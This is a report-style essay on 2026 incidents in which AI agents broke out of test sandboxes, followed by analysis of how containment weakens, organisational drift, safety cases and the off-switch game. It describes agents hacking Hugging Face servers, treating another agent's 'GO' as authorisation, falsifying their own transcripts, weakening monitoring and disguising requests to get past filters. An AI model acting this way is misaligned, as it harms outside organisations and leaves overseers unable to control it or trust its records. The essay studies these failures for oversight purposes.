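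Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the published description of the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the flag. Hundreds of them then looked for a way to fool this check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to copy. Either way they gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the flag.

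Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. Some noted in their reasoning that this was probably outside their task but continued anyway, while others withdrew from the message board. One agent held back because its instructions did not cover attacks on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything.

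Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to credentials that agents had collected, including some for Hugging Face. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel these on 20 July, they learned that it had already cancelled two in response to the attack. The two companies had been investigating the same attackers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

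Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It gradually subsided from 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, and METR could not establish why so many ended then. OpenAI's first alert came a week later. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI acted fast once it understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages. They blocked the test the same day and cut the sandboxes' network access. Stopping the model took longer, even though it ran on OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything that used this family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version running.

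### What outsiders could check

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not connected it to the tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate is believable because the agents described what they were doing quite openly, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was more critical. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), he calls close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

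The independent investigation covers the agents' behaviour much better than the overseers'. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier breaches in training and OpenAI's handling of its own investigation, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes. The public has only OpenAI's account of who knew what in May and June, and why they did not act.

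OpenAI also had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs and did not let the investigators use the model that had led the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told the magazine that people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The surviving records are not entirely reliable, because agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

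### Breaches that came to light later

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed some 141,000 of its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, two of which had not known. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) briefly mentions the case. The models should have stayed inside the test, but Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly. Some of the tests dated back to April and the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so its overseers learned of the earliest breach about three months too late to stop it. Meta has disclosed something similar, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

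AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a hacking test, so at most 16% of the runs contained one. The limit was unusually weak. According to OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, AISI had deliberately switched on internet access but had not told the agents how they could use it. In one of the two actions that OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model opened part of its test machine, with attack material on it, to the public internet. The set-up did not work, and it disappeared when the test ended. AISI classed the action as unsanctioned because it involved real services outside the test and the task did not require it. An employee would probably have known not to do this without being told, but the agents had no barrier or clear instruction to stop them.

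In June an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government did not hear about it until September, so for about three months it could not check whether the agent had reached individual patients' records or decide whether to close the site. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached such records. The government had set the restrictions, but OpenAI, a company in California, had the power to stop the agent.

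In another case, an outside security researcher, Rowan Howard-Jones, traced more than 16,000 probes of a United Nations statistics system to agents linked to OpenAI. The probes ran from 13 April to 19 June, at roughly 240 a day, according to Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026) (in Hungarian). The agents were apparently seeking public economic data. When their requests failed, they began disguising them to get past a filter, but as far as Howard-Jones could tell, there was no filter.

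Agents also wrote thousands of messages to one another on a German wiki. OpenAI knew of this for weeks before saying so publicly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports the company's explanation that the industry has no clear standard for disclosing odd behaviour that falls short of a conventional break-in. Even if that is true, OpenAI could still have told the wiki's owners.

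### The shutdown of 20 September

By September OpenAI had rebuilt much of its confinement and tightened its rules. On 26 August it announced that, after the most severe alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. A breach tested this rule less than four weeks later.

An unreleased model was training on a harmless task, identifying the author of a blog post from a few biographical clues. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering through which it questioned a public chatbot. Teknofilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* (in Spanish) reports that the first outside reply arrived at 9:50 and that the monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later,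 and someone stopped the run by hand at 12:34.

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically when the alert came. Clubic's *Après un nouvel incident, OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (in French) reports that the automatic stop never triggered. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Origo adds that staff were unsure whether they had to stop it themselves.

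The automatic stop failed, but the manual one worked as soon as somebody used it, so TechSpot's headline is only half right to call this a failed kill switch. Staff spent the two and a half hours in between deciding whether to stop the run. The automatic stop may have made that decision harder, since someone who expects serious alerts to end a run could assume that an alert was not serious if the run was still going. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the run by about 10:32, because the alert was correct and nobody could have rightly dismissed it as false by then.

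This breach did little damage. After its first successful test, the agent sent 18 more questions, four of them about getting more web access, and it never reliably identified the author. A model with a more dangerous task could have done a great deal of damage in the same time.

OpenAI's overseers had nonetheless become much quicker, as a comparison of its three main breaches shows.

| Unintended internet access | Time until someone at OpenAI noticed | Time from then until a stop |
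|---|---|---|
| From 26 May | At most a few days | About 40 days, until OpenAI took the package store offline |
| From 8 July | 11 days | About a day for the test, 10 days for every version of the model |
| 20 September | 12 minutes to the alert, 15 to a person | About two and a half hours |

The 12-minute figure makes the monitoring look somewhat better than it was. A second detector, built to catch this kind of traffic, had a setting that excluded the environment where the breach happened. When OpenAI searched the logs, it found other outside contacts. Its monitoring system had underrated the seriousness of these, in some cases because the agent had got nothing useful back.

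### Pauses, a cancelled launch and a restart

People at OpenAI used their authority several times that year, and it generally worked. In one case, before the Hugging Face attack became public, a model that OpenAI had trained to keep going for long periods treated the limits of its sandbox as another obstacle to get past. Only a limited group inside the company was using the model, under monitoring. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that it paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Few people relied on the model yet, so the pause caused little disruption.

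The pauses after July were more disruptive. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. At the end of that month, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Safety monitoring also takes an extra 20% of computing power during development, according to eWeek.

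After the September breach, OpenAI permanently stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models. Its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe enough to do, rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was now false. OpenAI deserves credit for treating the safety case as broken instead of just closing the gap and continuing, as it had in early July.

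Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that the company also cancelled the October launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly showed more deception in internal tests than its predecessors. This is perhaps the most expensive decision of the series, because a finished model earns nothing until it is released. However, customers did not yet depend on it, and OpenAI could still sell the earlier Astra.

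Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first had teams of its own agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. The interruption lasted between one and two weeks.

OpenAI itself decided when to begin and end each of these pauses. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let an official order such a stop, was still a bill. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

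### Configuration errors or a continuing problem

Plenty of evidence supports reading these events as the result of mistakes that people made in setting up their systems and can correct. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials, left its monitors unconnected and excluded one environment from a detector. Green points out that OpenAI had also left a known flaw in its operating system unrepaired for weeks. Anthropic's breaches came from badly configured tests. TechRadar's writer takes a similar view, arguing that the models did exactly what their designers had built them to do, which was to push hard for a high score.

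OpenAI's own experiments lend this reading some support. After the attack, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, and the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. A reduction that large would greatly help a company that runs one agent, but it helps less when the company runs thousands. If 10,000 agents each had a 5% chance of trying, about 500 would try. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about five, and in July a single agent set up the main message board.

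The other reading is that capable systems will keep finding such errors, however many people fix. Several of the flaws behind the July attack were in other companies' software and unknown even to its developers, so OpenAI could not have avoided them by configuring its own systems correctly. OpenAI closed one route on 5 and 6 July, but agents had another by 8 July. The September breach came after a two-week pause devoted largely to security. OpenAI says it closed that gap with two independent barriers, either of which would have been enough. It also says the model did this even though training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

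OpenAI leans towards this second reading. In its technical report, it warns that agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment, and that staff keep introducing new ones as they change their systems. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the July attack was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the match between a model's goals and its developers', as of security. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, calls the attack a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control. It adds that the missing filters might not have helped, since AISI had found general ways around those on GPT-5.6. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

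The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether the flaws will eventually run out. So far there is no sign that they will. Another flaw turned up after each round of repairs in 2026, and the agents that tested the sandboxes before the October restart found more. This time the agents were working for the defenders, which is encouraging. But when a model searches and finds no more flaws, that rules out only the flaws that model could find.

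An instruction to stop first and investigate afterwards would have helped people respond on 27 June and again on 20 September, whichever flaw the agents had used. It requires no new science, but managers would have to accept that some stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. OpenAI's decision to bar internet access altogether is also more reliable than adding another filter, because it removes the connection that a filter would have to protect. The company can do this for training, but it could hardly do it for customers who pay for agents that use the web.

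### Breaches missing from the record

This record includes only incidents that somebody noticed. The message board drew attention when it brought down a server, Hugging Face had a security team looking for intrusions, and the probes of the United Nations system left traces that an outsider could find. If an agent quietly copied a file from a small firm with no security staff, the incident would probably go unrecorded. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing and would not have learned of the breach if Anthropic had not gone looking.

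The number of known incidents has kept rising. METR had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the increase must come from people searching harder, so it does not show that breaches became more frequent. Agents can also affect the tools used to find breaches. In early October, OpenAI agents working on routine software changes twice weakened the company's own monitoring.

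Two independent searches would give a rough idea of how many breaches remain undiscovered. Suppose a company finds 20 breaches in its logs and outside researchers find 10, five of which are also on the company's list. The researchers have then found a quarter of the breaches the company knows about. If they also found a quarter of all breaches, the total is about 40. The two lists together contain 25, so about 15 remain undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because both groups would tend to miss the same inconspicuous breaches. The company would need to have kept its logs and to give the researchers access without first showing them its list.

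## How limits weaken or tighten over time

An overseer with a complete list of past breaches still could not tell how likely the next one is. Companies run more agents each month, the agents become more skilled, and the people around them change their habits, so a limit can weaken even when nobody has altered it. People also loosen limits on purpose, sometimes with good reason, as they did with early rules on genetic engineering.

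### More runs, more chances

If each run of an agent independently has probability p of ending in a breach, the chance that all n runs stay within their limits is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Anthropic's review of its own tests found three break-ins in about 141,000 runs, which gives a rough value for p of 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a company would have about a 19% chance of at least one breach in 10,000 runs and about an 88% chance in 100,000. To keep the chance below 1% over 100,000 runs, it would have to make a breach about 200 times less likely in each run.

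These figures are only an illustration. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one of the three incidents occurred in four separate runs, all against the same company. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles p and raises the figure for 10,000 runs to about 35%. Those four runs were also not independent, because the test's made-up target had the same name as a real company's website, so every agent that took the test could make the same mistake. Such shared faults make breaches cluster. For the same average rate, clustering makes a period with no breaches more likely than the formula implies, but it also means that one breach is likely to be accompanied by others.

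The choice of runs to count also greatly affects the rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much larger search, which found four models that had reached the open internet, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. Counting one event per model gives a rate of about 1 in 120 million. Most of those transcripts probably record harmless work, so this rate is a poor guide to hacking tests, just as the earlier rate is a poor guide to an office assistant. A company that uses the formula needs a separate p for each kind of work.

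Exposure also grows when each run gets longer, even if the number of runs stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If every hour of work carries the same small risk, one 50-hour run is as risky as 50 one-hour runs.

### A fixed barrier against growing skill

The formula keeps p constant, but an unchanged barrier becomes easier to pass as AI systems improve. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's simulated company network, for example, while GPT-6 Astra got through in every run it finished.

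The effect on long-term risk can be large. Suppose the rate of breaches, or hazard, starts at 1% a year and doubles every four months as the confined systems improve. The hazard then grows eightfold each year, reaching 0.01 × 8^t after t years. The total over T years is A = 0.01 × (8^T − 1) / (3 ln 2), and the chance of at least one breach in that time is 1 − e^(−A). The table compares this case with a constant hazard and one that doubles once a year.

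| Hazard, starting at 1% a year | Chance of a breach within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Doubles every year | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Doubles every four months | 3% | 26% | 91% |

All three of these barriers would probably go the first year without a breach, so an overseer could not tell from that year which one she had.

The starting hazard and the doubling times are invented. The calculation assumes that nobody repairs the barrier, that the hazard keeps rising in step with skill, and that systems remain equally inclined to test it. The last assumption may be too pessimistic. Of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, only the newest stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but if training makes models less inclined to cross limits, the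 hazard could fall while their skill rises.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same race as a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They point out that control may still be adequate as the gap widens if the safeguards started with plenty of margin, while a gap that never changes may have been unsafe from the beginning. Neither capability nor control has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate when the margin will run out.

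### The cost of holding back alone

Limits add expense and delay, so a developer may loosen its own if its rivals have none. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in February 2026 when it withdrew a promise to pause.

Anthropic made the promise in September 2023 in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which included a duty to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

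Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old trigger with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, and risk reports with provision for external review. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

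According to GovAI, Anthropic justified easing its safety restrictions mainly by pointing to a collective action problem. The level of catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers, so a developer that stops alone may lose its position without making the world much safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

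Suppose five developers each account for a fifth of the risk. A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses from its pause but removes at most a fifth of the risk, and less if its customers move to a more careless rival. The other four can reason the same way. All five may then continue, even if each would prefer that they all stop.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. He credits the company for saying so openly, which he thinks is better than quietly breaking the promise later. The objection is serious because a promise to pause matters most when a strong competitor gives the company a reason not to pause, and the new policy frees the company in those cases. On the other hand, if Anthropic would have broken the promise under pressure anyway, people who relied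 on it were less safe than they thought.

The change left the safeguards on Anthropic's models in place. Fable 5.1, released six months later, had a two-stage barrier against hacking requests. In August the company paused some of its riskier training, though no pledge required it to. So developers sometimes hold back on their own, but they decide when and for how long. They can also rewrite their rules quickly. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy from the first 20 months and another four from about three months of 2026. Frequent revision may mean the company is learning, but it makes the policy harder for outsiders to rely on.

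### Models that the limit does not cover

A developer can restrict only its own models, and other people may build or publish similar ones. OpenAI faced this problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It announced GPT-2 in February but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version about a twelfth of the size immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

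In August, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, two Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. When OpenAI released its full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay gave researchers some time to study the smaller versions. But GPT-2 turned out to be much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, so the episode cannot show how much a delay would help with a dangerous model.

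The main question today is how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trail the best closed ones. At the end of 2025, AISI put the lag at four to eight months, and the research group Epoch AI had recently estimated an average of about three months. If the lag for some dangerous skill is six months, filters on the closed models delay a determined attacker by about six months. However, general tests may misstate the lag for a particular skill.

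Once an open model can carry out attacks, people have to protect the targets. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that neither training models well nor controlling them helps against malicious users, so society also needs downstream defences. A six-month delay is valuable if hospitals and software companies use it to repair their systems, but otherwise the attacks do the same damage six months later.

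### Drift in organisations

Drift occurs when daily practice slowly departs from a written rule without anyone deciding to change the rule. The best studies of it come from organisations that took safety seriously and had many rules.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any damage to the rings. Engineers first found a damaged ring after a flight in 1981. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Over successive flights, more damage came to seem normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had largely followed NASA's procedures, but that their standard for acceptable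 damage had loosened.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Under the written plan, no aircraft was to enter the area before fighters had searched it. But helicopter crews had long been going in first because their missions required it, and they used a different radio frequency from the fighters. Snook used the term "practical drift" for the way each group adjusts the rules to suit its own work while assuming that the other groups still follow the original ones. The mismatch causes no trouble until the groups suddenly have to depend on one another.

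In both cases people learned the wrong lesson from a period without accidents. Staff at an AI company can do the same with alerts. If 50 alerts in a row turn out to be harmless, the person on duty will probably take the next one less seriously, even if the written instructions still require staff to treat every alert as real.

There is some evidence that AI developers depart from their own rules without meaning to. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool, summarises a disclosure that OpenAI made in May 2026. Some training had accidentally rewarded models partly on their written reasoning, which OpenAI's policy forbids. A model trained this way could learn to write reasoning that earns rewards and leaves out what its overseers need to see. The mistake affected several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 before OpenAI corrected it.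 OpenAI found no clear sign that these models had become harder to monitor, and asked outside groups to check. This is only a partial example of drift, because it was an error and not a habit that people had come to accept.

OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so overseers may get less warning when a limit is weakening.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He argues, in an essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that people need to look beyond specific rules and new laws, to culture. Vaughan's study supports him, since more procedures would not obviously have saved the shuttle. But outsiders can't inspect a culture as they can a rule. Unannounced drills would give them something to measure. An auditor could trigger a false alert of the highest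 priority and time how long the staff on duty take to stop the run.

### Slow capture

The managers in the earlier hospital example had a working switch, but the consequences of using it would have been unacceptable. Slow capture leads to this position. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts it as an accidental loss of control. Even if AI systems never resist or breach a limit, people who have relied on them for long enough may lose essential skills or control of infrastructure, or may no longer be able to agree to switch the systems off.

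Suppose a faulty system will do 20 units of harm if it keeps running. Stopping it would do 5 units of harm in the first year, and that figure rises by 50% each year as experienced staff leave and other services come to rely on the system. In the fourth year, stopping it would do about 17 units of harm, so it is still worthwhile. In the fifth year the figure is about 25, and an overseer who compares the two harms leaves the system on, even though the fault is no worse and the switch still works.

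OpenAI faced a mild version of this in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the old model and protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired it in February 2026, so the protests delayed its removal but didn't prevent it. A hospital or a power company would find it much harder to do without a system than these users did.

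Developers may come to depend on AI for their own security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a model suspected of misbehaving belongs to the same family as the models doing this work, the company can't shut down the whole family without losing its defenses. It could avoid this by keeping an unrelated system, or enough human staff, to take over.

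Gruetzemacher recommends preparing society for shutdowns in advance, with more resilient supplies of food, medicines and power. He argues that officials are more likely to order a stop when they know the harm will be manageable. In the numerical example, if the harm from a stop grew by 10% a year instead of 50%, a stop would remain worthwhile for 15 years instead of four. For accidental loss of control, he also favours circuit breakers, which interrupt a process automatically and reset quickly, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading. People are more willing to use a stop that lasts ten minutes than one that might last a month.

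### Incidents and outside checks

Limits also get tighter, and most of the tightening in 2026 followed an incident. OpenAI built tests from the failures of its long-running model, and it reports that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is useful evidence that the models did not just learn to pass the tests.

Incidents at a few companies can also lead to advice for all of them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten practices that three US agencies published on 16 October. The agencies advise developers to give agents access only to what their tasks require and to let senior leaders decide whether the risk is low enough to start or resume training. They also want developers to have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. A developer that adopts this practice no longer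 assumes that all is well when a monitor reports nothing. Before restarting the agents, staff should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work.

These practices are voluntary, as is the accord on internal and external auditors that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some members of Congress want to make independent evaluation and incident reporting compulsory, but as of early December they had not agreed on a bill. Public attention after an incident helps such proposals, but it may fade before a legislature finishes its work.

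Staff who have watched a small irregularity for months may no longer see it as one, and incidents alone don't correct this. External audits help because the auditor sees the irregularity for the first time. An auditor who depends on the company for access and future work is a weaker check than one appointed by a regulator. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Common standards would reduce the penalty for being careful, although the three companies would presumably have a large say in setting them.

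### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. This is the kind of written argument that broke down at OpenAI in September. Eight days after the September breach, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

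Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof, so a test stops unless somebody can justify continuing it. When OpenAI's responders found agents misusing the package store in June, the hacking test went on because nobody made a strong enough case for stopping it. A safety case also lists the assumptions its argument depends on, so staff can recognise a discovery that should end the test. This makes drift harder, because people who want to accept a new irregularity have to change the written argument.

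The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Several of them correspond to things that went wrong earlier in the year:

- Developers store agents' transcripts where nobody, including an agent, can alter them afterwards.
- The automated graders that give out rewards cannot see a model's written reasoning.
- Developers track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
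- A live monitor alerts a person and pauses the run automatically before it does harm.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its public release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

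OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody anticipated. An AI system might also search for the weakest point in its limits, which the load on an aircraft wing does not do. OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough, though an internal advisory group may review the decision and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process. People under pressure to release a product can learn to write convincing safety cases, just as they can learn to approve changes without reading them. An outside reviewer with the power to reject the safety case would be a better safeguard.

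### When repairs can keep pace

To keep the hazard from growing, each repair has to remove at least as much of it as the latest gain in skill added. In the earlier example, the hazard doubles every four months, and the chance of a breach within three years is 91% if nobody repairs the barrier. If people repair it at the end of each four-month period and each repair removes half of the hazard, the chance is about 4%. If each repair removes only 30%, the chance is about 21% and rises by more each year.

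More capable models can help strengthen a sandbox, because a model that can find a way out can also find the flaw that needs repair. OpenAI now continually runs the kind of escape test that preceded its October restart, using its strongest models. Such testing helps if the developer uses its best model to test the barrier before putting that model to work behind it, and if the developer can repair the flaws the model finds. Flaws in other companies' software may take longer to repair. The model might also conceal a flaw, and the American agencies advise using AI systems as testers only where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems.

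AI as Normal Technology is cautiously optimistic that control can keep up. According to the essay, known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and companies need to invest in research, usable tools and changes that get their staff to adopt them. The writers admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. Their optimism now depends on companies doing what many recently failed to do. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, is more worried about detection, which she argues has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

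Repairs are most likely to work when one developer holds every copy of a model, detects breaches quickly and can stop running the model while it fixes them. Publishing the weights puts copies outside the developer's control, and slow capture leaves the developer unable to stop running the model.

A developer can also slow the growth in skill by waiting longer before training or using a stronger model. In the example, if the hazard doubled every eight months instead of every four, repairs that removed 30% of it every four months would be just enough to stop it from rising, and the chance of a breach within three years would fall from about 21% to about 3%. But a developer that waits alone may fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes the company's proposal to require all developers to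 show adequate safeguards at a series of agreed thresholds before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not yet said where the threshold should lie or how a developer would pass.

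## Would a highly capable system keep accepting human authority?

How often people have to repair a barrier depends partly on the system it confines. A system that accepted correction would seldom test its limits, while one that did not might look for a new way round them after every repair. Asking which kind a developer has built means treating the system as if it had goals. This requires no feelings or wishes, only behaviour that reliably steers towards some result, as the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face steered towards passing a test.

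### The off-switch game

A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He and three colleagues looked for a system that would leave its off switch alone anyway.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once, giving her no chance to stop it; tell her its plan and wait for her answer; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for her, but it is unsure what that is.

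Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its human overseer with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1, on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, she allows only the good action, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7. Waiting is better because her decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfect judge, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The result does not hold if the robot treats the switch as a random hazard, because a random shutdown would carry no information about the action.

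Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − ε) − 6ε, or 7 − 13ε, which is more than 1 as long as ε is below 6/13, about 46%. This robot would therefore defer to someone who is right only 55% of the time. A more confident robot would defer only to someone who makes far fewer mistakes, as the table shows for the same two payoffs.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
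|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is completely certain defers only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. Their model assumes that people err less often when more is at stake. This is more realistic than a fixed error rate, but it does not necessarily make a confident robot defer. Suppose a person wrongly stops the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 2% of the time. A robot that is 98% sure its action is good then expects a value of about 8.6 from waiting for her decision, compared with 9.4 from acting.

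The robot's confidence may be mistaken. If it believes the chance of a good result is 98% when the true figure is 70%, and she errs 10% of the time, it will act at once. Acting at once is then worth 1 to her on average, whereas waiting would have been worth 5.7. If its confidence is justified, acting at once is better for her, worth 9.4 compared with about 8.8 for waiting. But the robot acts without her final decision in both cases, and she may be unable to tell which case she is in. The problem probably grows with capability, since a more capable system may have good reason to be confident about proposals that people find harder to judge.

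Designers could make the robot less confident, but that would also make it less useful, because a robot that asks about everything gets little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

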